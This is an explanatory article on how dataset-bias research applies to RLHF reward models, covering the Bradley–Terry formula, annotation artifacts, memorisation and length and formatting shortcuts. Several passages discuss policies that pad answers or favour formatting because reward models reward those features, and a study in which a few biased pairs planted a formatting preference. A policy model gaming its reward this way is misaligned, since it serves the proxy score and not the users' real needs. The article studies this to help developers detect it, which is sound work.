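# What dataset-bias research teaches about reward models and human preference data

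## From labelled datasets to preference data

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers train it on preference data, in which each record contains a prompt, two or more responses, and which response a person preferred. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way.

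The first half of the procedure is fairly ordinary supervised learning, in which people supply labels and a model learns to predict them. Researchers have long studied how a labelled dataset can mislead the model trained on it, mostly with classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into one of a few categories. Preference data are similar enough to labelled photographs that at least some of the findings probably apply, but there are too many differences to assume that all of them do.

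### Labelled examples and dataset bias

In supervised learning, a dataset is a collection of inputs, each with a label. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the labels, and developers then test the model on examples they held back from the same collection. This procedure gives the model no information about why an input has its label, so the model can rely on any feature that correlates with the label.

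Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of cows and camels, where nearly every cow stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand. If it uses only the colour of the ground, it will get almost all of the training photographs right, and almost all of the held-back photographs too, because they come from the same collection and share this pattern. But it will label a cow on a beach "camel". Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the data but isn't part of what "cow" means.

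Dataset bias occurs when the patterns in a dataset differ from those of the task that developers have in mind. The term does not imply prejudice. Photos of animals, for example, mostly show them in their natural habitats because that is where photographers find them. The usual test cannot detect the bias because the test examples share it.

### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the rest of the process into collecting preferences to train a reward model and optimising the language model against that reward model. It helps to divide the first step further.

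Developers first sample two or more responses to a prompt, preferably from the model they are training or a closely related one. Models differ in writing style, and Lambert reports that training is more effective when the compared responses come from a related model than when they come from unrelated models.

Next they collect choices. A labeller, the person who supplies the preference, sees the responses side by side and picks one. Some interfaces ask for a grade on a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. They ask for choices because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and because many requests have nothing to check an answer against. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that developers use preferences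 when there is no right answer, as with two poems about the same goldfish.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference record. The prompt is a student's question about how to answer a professor's email concerning a late assignment. The preferred response advises a polite apology and supplies a draft. The rejected one tells the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. Zeng and colleagues take the choice to reflect politeness and professionalism, which is surely the natural reading, but the preferred response is also more than twice as long and contains text the student can copy. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. A reward model that learned "longer is better" from this pair would therefore fit it as well as one that learned "politer is better", just as an image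 classifier that learned to detect grass would fit the cow photographs as well as one that learned to detect cows.

Unlike "cow", which is true or false of a single photograph, "chosen" describes a response only in comparison with the other response in its pair, so both responses may be wrong or both excellent.

The third step turns the choices into scores. Nearly all the mathematics of reward models rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

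$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. One way to derive the formula is to assume that the labeller perceives each response's score with some random error and picks the response whose score seems higher. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

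Turned round, it gives the score difference that corresponds to a given rate of preference $p$:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If labellers prefer the first response 55% of the time, the difference is $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. The difference is zero at 50% and about 2.20 at 90%, so 0.20 is a faint preference.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They minimise the average over the dataset of the loss $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which shrinks as the chosen response's reward rises relative to the rejected one's. If a hundred labellers judged the same pair and 55 chose the first response, the best fit for that pair would be a reward difference of 0.20. When each pair has only one judgement, the 55% has to come from many different pairs that resemble one another in some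 respect. If the longer response wins 55 times in 100 across a dataset, and the model has no other information to use, it will learn to give the longer response about 0.20 more reward.

The probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt therefore changes no probability, so the choices alone never determine a unique reward function. Each score also has to combine everything a labeller might care about into one number. Lambert lists honesty, tone, format and length among the factors, along with the labeller's culture and the design of the interface. A single score also forces preferences into a consistent order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, but human choices do not always follow this pattern.

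The last step is to train the policy. Maximising the score alone would let the policy drift as far as it liked from sensible text, so developers add a penalty for leaving the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt $x$ the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

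The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

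The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $r(x,y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \ln Z(x)$ into the objective gives $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

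The new policy is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. A response that the starting policy could never produce stays impossible, however high its score. For any two responses, the odds between them are multiplied by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and a score difference of 0.20, that factor is about 1.22, which matches the labellers' 55 to 45 odds. A smaller $\beta$ makes the factor larger, which is how training can enlarge a small bias.

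Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Developers therefore approach the solution by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The formula describes the policy that this process moves toward, but a real training run may stop well short of it.

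Developers have two common ways to use preferences without this last stage. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the policy unchanged, draw N responses to a prompt and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Raising N has roughly the effect of lowering $\beta$, since it selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model. It replaces the reward with $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and fits the policy to the recorded choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. Zeng and colleagues show that the intractable normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels because the loss depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

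### Five findings and the question of outer alignment

At least five findings from research on classifiers might apply to preference data. The table lists each original finding on the left and the corresponding hypothesis about preference data on the right. Some of these hypotheses fit better than others.

| Finding | In a classifier | In preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation artifact | The way people made the dataset leaves a pattern that predicts the label without bearing on the task. | The way people produced or compared the responses leaves a pattern that predicts the choice, perhaps even with the prompt hidden. |
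| Labeller bias | The labels depend on who supplied them, and the model learns those people's habits. | The choices depend on who is in the labeller pool, and the score reflects that pool's tastes. |
| Shortcut | The model relies on a spurious feature, such as grass, that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. | The score rises with a surface feature, such as length, whether or not the response is better. |
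| Proxy target | The label records something that is easy to measure, such as spending on health care, in place of what matters, such as need for it. | A labeller's choice between two texts stands in for something else, such as whether the advice is true or would help. |
| Underspecification | Many models fit the data equally well and behave differently on new inputs. | Many reward models predict the recorded choices equally well and disagree about responses that no labeller has compared. |

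The rows overlap, and annotation artifacts and shortcuts are especially easy to confuse because artifacts often lead to shortcuts. An artifact is a property of the dataset and exists whether or not any model exploits it. A shortcut is a rule that a particular model has learned, and it can come from an artifact or from a real pattern in the world, such as camels usually living in deserts.

These findings interest AI alignment researchers because a reward model supplies the objective for training another model. A biased photograph classifier gives wrong answers about photographs, whereas a fault in a reward model's dataset becomes a fault in what the policy learns to pursue. Outer alignment is the question of whether the training objective matches what its designers want. LessWrong, an online forum where much of this vocabulary took shape, contrasts it with inner alignment, the problem of getting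 a model to aim at any chosen objective at all. A policy that pads its answers because the reward model rewards padding looks like an outer alignment failure. The distinction is less clear in practice, and the forum's entry cautions that experienced researchers often cannot tell the two apart.

### Where reward models remain in use

RLHF no longer has the near-monopoly it had in 2023. Developers now also use verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running tests on a computer program. Some use rubrics for open-ended tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as breaking the quality of a response into explicit criteria, which a language model judges one by one before a program combines the verdicts into a score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) states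 that preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check.

One current recipe shows the division of labour. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on an open language model from Nvidia, lays out a sequence of training stages. Instruction-following gets an automatic check (is the answer under 200 words, as the prompt demanded?), and competitive programming gets test cases. Between them sits an RLHF stage of around 30 training steps, aimed at creative writing and at problems in coding and mathematics that have no automatic check. The developers set the KL coefficient to 0.03 in that stage, to protect the model's other abilities, and to zero in several of the others. (They also rescale the rewards within each group of responses, so 0.03 does not go straight into the formula above.)

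The reward model in that stage is "generative", meaning that it is a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the family, lists the data behind the reward model: HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences; a selection of votes from Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots; and some synthetic examples about safety. It also cites several studies in which generative reward models handled new cases better than traditional Bradley–Terry ones. The formula for scores may therefore not apply to every current system, but the dataset still matters because the reward model still learns from human choices. Nvidia's developers evidently do not trust the reward model on length, because they add a bonus for concise answers of good quality. They have some cause to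 worry, since *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that policies trained against a reward model wrote longer answers the more open-ended their training prompts were.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models altogether. Its developers use simple rules and test cases where those suffice. For tasks that are hard to verify, they have the policy itself act as the judge, guided by rubrics, and train its judging along with its writing. They say this needs only a small set of human annotations. Having fewer labels leaves less room for bias in who labels or how, but each label then carries more weight, and the rubrics bring in the preferences of whoever or whatever wrote them.

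## Annotation artifacts: what predicts the label without the task

The standard example of an annotation artifact comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A model should not be able to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, because a sentence like "The man is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others.

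### How crowd workers gave the labels away

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) used photo captions as premises. A crowd worker read each caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. MultiNLI, a later dataset, used the same method with more varied premises, including fiction, letters and telephone speech.

People who write these sentences over and over develop tricks, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified some of them in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To write a true sentence, workers made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an "animal" or a beach to "outdoors". To write one that might be true, labeled "neutral", they added a purpose or an adjective, as when a woman selling bamboo sticks became a woman selling them to provide for her family. To write a false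 one, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that people were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. The instructions probably encouraged some of this, because their example gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence for a caption about two dogs running through a field.

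Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier, which uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same test with a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. This kind of test is called a partial-input baseline. If a model beats chance without the part of the input that the task depends on, the rest of the input must contain clues to the label.

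Models with access to both sentences may not rely on the same clues, so Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may exist because the second group is harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is still far better than guessing, so the model had learned a good deal about inference. But its overall score of 86.5% surely overstated how well it could do the task. Deleting the easy examples from the training data can also create new artifacts. If the developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would start to predict that the label was *not* contradiction.

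Labellers of preference data usually judge text that already exists, so it matters whether artifacts arise only when people write the examples. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. On SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses, the model beat always guessing the most common label by 20 to 35 percentage points. In five datasets, people only judged ready-made pairs. The model did no better than that guess on three of these and beat it by five to seven points on the other two. This is mildly reassuring about judging, but less so about machine-made text, because the gain was 21 points on one dataset that a program had generated from templates.

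Language models produce stronger annotation artifacts than crowd workers do. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, rebuilt part of SNLI by giving three language models the instructions that the crowd workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, nearly always in hypotheses meant to contradict the premise. Ten well-chosen words were enough to classify more than 60% of the examples in each of the three model-written datasets.

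### Should any single feature predict a preference?

Intuitively, the word "nobody" should not reveal the label in natural language inference. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) formalized this intuition by defining a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, each feature $x_i$ must satisfy $P(y=1 \mid x_i=1) = 0.5$, so only combinations of features are informative. They argue that understanding language is a competency problem. Even "amazing" in a film review should not by itself count as evidence of praise, since a competent reader knows it can follow "not" or be sarcastic.

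They also have a simple model of how artifacts arise. Suppose that someone who is collecting examples draws them from a fair source, but whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, throws the review away with probability $r$ and draws again. For every positive review containing the word that survives, only $1-r$ negative ones do, so

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{``amazing''}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

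If $r = 0.18$, the word predicts praise 55% of the time. Collecting more examples the same way doesn't change that rate, but makes the bias easier to detect. The usual test statistic for a word that appears $n$ times and goes with one label at rate $\hat p$ is $z = 2\sqrt{n}\,(\hat p - 0.5)$. At 55%, $z$ is 1 after a hundred appearances, which could easily be chance, and 10 after ten thousand, which is too large to put down to chance. Gardner and colleagues ran this test (adjusted for three labels) on every word in SNLI and found far more words associated with a label than earlier studies had noticed. These included ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which go with neutral hypotheses because they introduce purposes.

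Preferences do not fit this definition well. Labellers should almost always prefer a recipe that gives the oven temperature to one that leaves it out, so completeness should predict the label by itself. In the Bradley–Terry model, any feature that consistently adds to the score moves the preference rate away from 50%, so a task that met the definition could have no generally good features. Gardner and colleagues themselves accept that using "amazing" is sensible if the aim is to classify reviews accurately rather than to test whether a machine understands language. A reward model's job is closer to the first aim.

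The arithmetic still applies, and it shows what the definition was doing. Let $p$ be the rate at which labellers would prefer a response with some feature to one without it on a fair sample of pairs. Now suppose the dataset loses a fraction $r$ of the pairs in which the response with the feature lost. The recorded rate $p'$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln(1-r).$$

The left side is the score difference that a Bradley–Terry reward model learns for the feature. With $p = 0.60$ and $r = 0.20$, the difference rises from 0.41 to 0.63 and the recorded rate from 60% to about 65%. But the dataset would look the same if labellers preferred the feature 65% of the time and nobody had discarded anything. Gardner and colleagues can distinguish bias from a real effect only because they assume that $p$ is 0.5. For preferences, somebody has to measure $p$, perhaps by showing labellers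 counterfactual pairs. Without that measurement, the test can identify which features predict the choice, but not which of them are spurious.

The strict definition works better for one class of features, those that make a response better for some prompts and worse for others. A refusal is a good response to a request for nerve gas instructions and a bad response to a request for a pancake recipe. Brevity is similar, since some prompts ask for one word and others for an essay. A reward model that gives every refusal the same penalty, whatever the prompt, is not doing its task, much as a classifier that only checks for the word "nobody" is not doing inference.

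### Traces of the generating model

Language models wrote most of the text in preference data, so the artifacts to look for are the models' writing habits. Many datasets mix responses from several models. For example, the widely used UltraFeedback takes four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 models. If one model wins more often than the rest, its usual openings and layouts will predict that its response is chosen, even on prompts where that response is worse.

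The clearest cases arise when developers mark the stronger model's response as preferred without consulting a labeller. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using direct preference optimisation on pairs in which every preferred response came from GPT-4o and every rejected one from the smaller model being trained. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could easily separate the two sets of responses. The resulting models did about as well as others on general benchmarks but were worse at resisting harmful requests than models trained on pairs of their own responses. Wang and colleagues infer that the models learned GPT-4o's style instead of its caution. This is plausible, but a separable dataset doesn't prove which features the model used. The result is another reason to follow Lambert's advice to compare responses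 from related models.

A reward model's bias towards one language model's writing doesn't always come from the preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that they give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. Training on preference data collected for a particular family of models also raised the scores of that family's responses, but the bias towards the base model's text remained when the benchmark's developers separated the reward models by training data.

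### What reward models memorise

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) is the most detailed study of these traces in human preference data. It used two datasets in which the people who wrote the prompts also chose between the responses. The first, PRISM, has about 1,400 labellers and 57,900 preference pairs. In the first turn of a conversation, each labeller scored up to four responses, drawn from a pool of 21 models, from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model then wrote both responses in each later turn. The second, Community Alignment, has about 770 labellers and 137,000 pairs in the English subset that the study used. One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote all the responses, and the labeller picked the best of four.

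For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on different random subsets. Every pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other five. They could then measure the counterfactual memorisation of each pair,

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big],$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the labeller preferred. If the models that trained on a pair give the labeller's choice a probability of 0.95 on average, and the models that never saw it give 0.55, then the pair's CM is 0.40. The models could get it right only by having seen it. A CM near zero is ambiguous, since it can mean that models predict the choice well either way or badly either way, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two terms separately. They described each response by 84 features, such as length, politeness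 and flattery, added what the datasets record about labellers and models, and fitted a small neural network to predict the three quantities for each pair.

On PRISM, the identity of the models that wrote the two responses was one of the strongest predictors of the label. The reward models never saw the names, so they must have worked from style. They came to favour the writing of broadly the same models that people favoured. When a labeller rejected a favoured model's response, the reward models did somewhat worse on the pair if they had trained on it and much worse if they hadn't. They had learned which models to favour and memorised the exceptions. This rule has some value because some models do write better answers, but labellers weren't judging authorship, and a rule about 21 particular models is little help with a new one.

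Community Alignment removes this artifact because every response has the same author. Its problem was instead related to how the labellers were recruited. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from labellers with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these labellers joined in a second wave of recruitment, which was meant to bring in more people with that level of education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain the worse performance, and they conclude that the models memorised a trait of the group.

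That conclusion seems doubtful. They held out whole labellers, so when one member of the group was missing from a training subset, most of the others were still in it. A pattern common to the group should have carried over to the missing member, but it didn't. This suggests that the models memorised each member individually, or perhaps that the members' tastes vary more than other people's. Education and recruitment wave also coincide so closely that it is impossible to tell from the data which matters.

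Verhoeven and colleagues also argue that reward models memorise the wrong pairs. Ideally, a model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the close calls. They found that including a pair in the training data improved performance on it most when the margin was wide, meaning that the labeller thought one response far better. On PRISM, performance on training pairs rose steadily with the margin, while performance on held-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. Wide-margin pairs were therefore easy for the labeller but not for a model that had never seen them. The PRISM training objective itself used the margin, which may have produced part of the effect. However, the Community Alignment models had no direct access to a margin and showed the same tendency, so the objective is probably not the whole explanation.

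The last pattern is that the models applied some rules too widely. They generalised readily to pairs where the labeller preferred the response that did as the prompt asked, but had to memorise pairs where the labeller preferred a refusal. They also applied the rule "pick the longer response" too widely. Some of the most heavily memorised pairs on PRISM had a preferred response of a single word.

It is hard to judge how far this extends to the reward models that developers actually use. The models tested here had 1 billion parameters. A smaller version of the PRISM experiment with 3-billion-parameter models gave strongly correlated results and slightly more memorisation, but Verhoeven and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about models above 10 billion. They trained for three passes through the data because they wanted memorisation to show up, even though accuracy on held-out data peaked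 after one. This must exaggerate memorisation compared with stopping at the peak, but they also adjusted only about 2% of each model's parameters, which tends to reduce it. The estimates are noisy, with only five held-out runs per pair, and the features accounted for 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. The links are also associations, since nobody tested whether rewriting one model's answer in another's style changed the score.

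### How few biased pairs it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran a causal experiment on formatting. They started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example with bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the responses differed only in formatting, and labelled the formatted one as preferred. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new counterfactual pairs for each type of formatting. An unbiased model should pick the formatted version about half the time.

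| Biased pairs added | Formatted version wins (bold) | Formatted version wins (lists) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

With 200 test pairs, sampling error is around seven points either way, so most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be chance. Two are far too large to be chance. Raising the share of biased pairs from zero to 0.14% increased the win rate of lists by 20.5 points, and raising it from 0.35% to 0.70% increased the win rate of bold text by 22 points. Policies trained against these reward models also showed the bias.

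The experiment doesn't show that a preference dataset must be more than 99% clean to be safe, because its design made the bias especially easy to learn. The added pairs differed only in formatting, so a reward model could fit them only by learning to reward formatting, and no other pair in the data gave evidence against doing so. In an ordinary dataset, many rejected responses also contain bold text. The percentage is also a poor guide to how strong the evidence was. In a dataset this size, 0.14% is about a hundred pairs, and a feature that wins in all hundred has a $z$ of 10 in the test that Gardner and colleagues use. That is a strong artifact among the pairs where the feature varies, however small their share of the dataset. To catch such cases, developers can count wins and losses for each feature and be most suspicious of features that are rare and one-sided.

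### Hiding the prompt

The hypothesis-only test has a counterpart for preference data. Developers could train a reward model on the responses without their prompts, then compare how often it picks the response the labeller preferred with the 50% expected by chance. They could also make this comparison with a finished reward model, giving it no prompt or the wrong prompt.

Response-only accuracy above 50% would be weaker evidence of artifacts in preference data than the equivalent score is in natural language inference. Some responses are rude, garbled or false whatever the prompt was, and a labeller is right to reject them. The excess over chance would therefore reflect both real quality and artifacts, and would at most give an upper bound on the effect of artifacts. That would still be useful, but there seems to be no published response-only accuracy for any of the standard datasets of human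 preferences between texts. The available evidence comes from related tests.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters and replaced each prompt in two of its training datasets with other prompts from the same data. On average, the difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses stayed close to its original value. A model that relied on the prompt should have lost most of its preference, since neither response was written for the new prompt. However, the model had never trained on mismatched text, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real prompts. They point out that ordinary training does little to prevent a model from ignoring the prompt. Each pair of responses typically appears with a single prompt, so a model can lower its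 loss on the pair without using the prompt.

To measure the effect they split the score into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part. Write $\Delta r(x)$ for the score difference between two responses under prompt $x$. The prompt-free difference is the number $\Delta_0$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta_0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

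where the average runs over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have led to these two responses. Once $\Delta_0$ is subtracted, what remains favours neither response on average. In one test they built a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time, and the prompt-free difference grew quickly for those pairs during training, as it should if it detects this sort of rule.

The weighting makes the measure harder to interpret on real data. If two responses could only have come from one prompt, the average is over that prompt alone, and $\Delta_0$ equals the whole score difference. A pair of answers about the boiling point of mercury would then count as entirely prompt-free, even if the reward model used the question to score them. A large prompt-free part is a reason to look for artifacts, but it doesn't measure how much of the score is due to them.

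The closest published match to the hypothesis-only result comes from reward models that score answers to questions about images. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) removed the image in both training and testing, and accuracy on three datasets fell only from 87.1% to 85.4%, from 100% to 99.5% and from 87.0% to 85.5%. The written question stayed in, so this isn't a no-prompt test. In the dataset with near-perfect scores, each rejected answer was a good answer with invented details inserted, and a model could learn to spot the insertions without checking them against the picture. A reward model trained on that dataset, with images, scored 47.8% on one of the others, slightly below chance. Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers barely reduced the text-only accuracy, so length was not the main clue.

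In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to a math problem with the question deleted. Averaged over four benchmarks, the chosen solutions were right 66.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% when the question was included and 64.4% without a reward model. These reward models were trained on labels of correct and incorrect, not on preferences. The small drop need not mean that they relied on artifacts, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so much of it can be checked without the question. When Xu and colleagues kept the question but changed its numbers, the scores changed a lot. This shows that the model did use the question when it was present, which the deletion test alone would not have shown.

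A better design makes the prompt determine which response is right. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, starts with several responses in different styles and gives each one a prompt that makes it the right answer. For a terse, formal definition of armed robbery, the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and for a chatty one it asks for an explanation suited to a community workshop for teenagers. If a test compares each pair of responses under both prompts, a reward model that ignores the prompt will score the same response higher both times, so its accuracy will be exactly 50%, however well it judges the responses themselves. In such a test, no feature of a response can predict the label by itself, a condition that Gardner and colleagues set and that ordinary preference data can't meet. Three reward models from the Skywork series scored between 65% and 70% on *RMGAP*, so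 they evidently use the prompt, but on roughly a third of the comparisons they still gave the higher score to the response that the prompt had not asked for.

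## Shortcuts: length and other surface features

An annotation artifact does harm only if a model learns to use it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on ordinary benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. The paper distinguishes shortcuts from overfitted rules, which fail even on held-out examples from the same dataset, and from the intended rule, which also works on data from elsewhere.

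*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) demonstrated a shortcut in natural language inference. In the standard training data, a premise that contains every word of the hypothesis usually entails it. The paper introduced a test set, HANS, in which that rule is wrong half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. Models that did well on the ordinary test were nearly perfect on HANS where word overlap gave the right answer, and mostly far below chance where it gave the wrong one. Adding similar examples to the training data helped a great deal, which suggests that the models could learn the distinction but the original data had rarely required it.

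Word overlap with the prompt barely affects reward models. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared accuracy on pairs where the preferred response repeated more of the prompt's words with accuracy on pairs where it repeated fewer. For three reward models, the two figures differed by at most about three percentage points. When they split the pairs by length instead, one model built on Llama 3 was right 95.1% of the time when the preferred response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. A 70-billion-parameter model showed almost no gap (96.7% and 95.7%). The mechanism behind shortcuts may well carry over from classifiers to reward models, but researchers have to look for the cues afresh in each kind of data, and even in each model.

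### Why training finds the easy rule first

Length is easier to detect than truth, so a reward model may learn to rely on length even when truth predicts the label better. A toy model shows why.

Suppose that in every pair one response is longer and one is better, not necessarily the same one. Let $f_L$ be $1$ if the first response is the longer one and $-1$ if it is the shorter one, and define $f_Q$ for quality in the same way. The reward difference is

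$$\Delta r = w_L s_L f_L + w_Q s_Q f_Q.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$, which start at zero. The fixed numbers $s$ measure how strongly the underlying language model already represents each feature. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to $s(2p-1)$, where $p$ is how often the response with that feature wins. The feature contributes $sw$ to the reward difference, so after this step its contribution is proportional to $s^2(2p-1)$.

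Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time, the better response wins 80% of the time, and the model represents length three times as strongly as quality. Length's initial contribution is then proportional to $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ and quality's to $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$, so length counts three times as much as quality even though it predicts the preferred response less accurately.

With unlimited data and training time, the strengths $s$ would stop mattering. If the two features are independent given the label, their contributions converge to the log odds, which are 0.41 for length and 1.39 for quality. But developers often train reward models for only one or two passes through the data. Each pair also changes the weights less as the model becomes confident about it, so the pairs that length already explains contribute less to learning about quality.

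Length still contributes 0.41 in the ideal case because it predicts the label in these data. More training corrects exaggeration, but it can't remove a pattern in the labels. A reward model can therefore favour length because it exaggerates the labellers' preference or because it reproduces that preference accurately, and the two problems need different remedies.

### Length in early open reward models

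*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of this shortcut. It used Llama models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by now, but it examined each part of the RLHF process, as few later studies have. Its three datasets had different kinds of labels. In WebGPT, labellers compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, so no labeller chose between them.

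| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after policy training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The correlations come from sets of eight responses to the same prompt, so they aren't a side effect of some prompts needing longer answers. They differ sharply from the top row, especially for WebGPT, where the longer response won only 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.23.

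The correlation measures how closely score follows length, not how large the length bonus is. A reward model that gave a tiny bonus for each extra word and responded to nothing else would have a correlation of 1. A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in score ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$). This could be because the bonus is large or because the model has learned little else. The model's accuracy suggests the second explanation, since it beat the rule "choose the longer one" by only six points.

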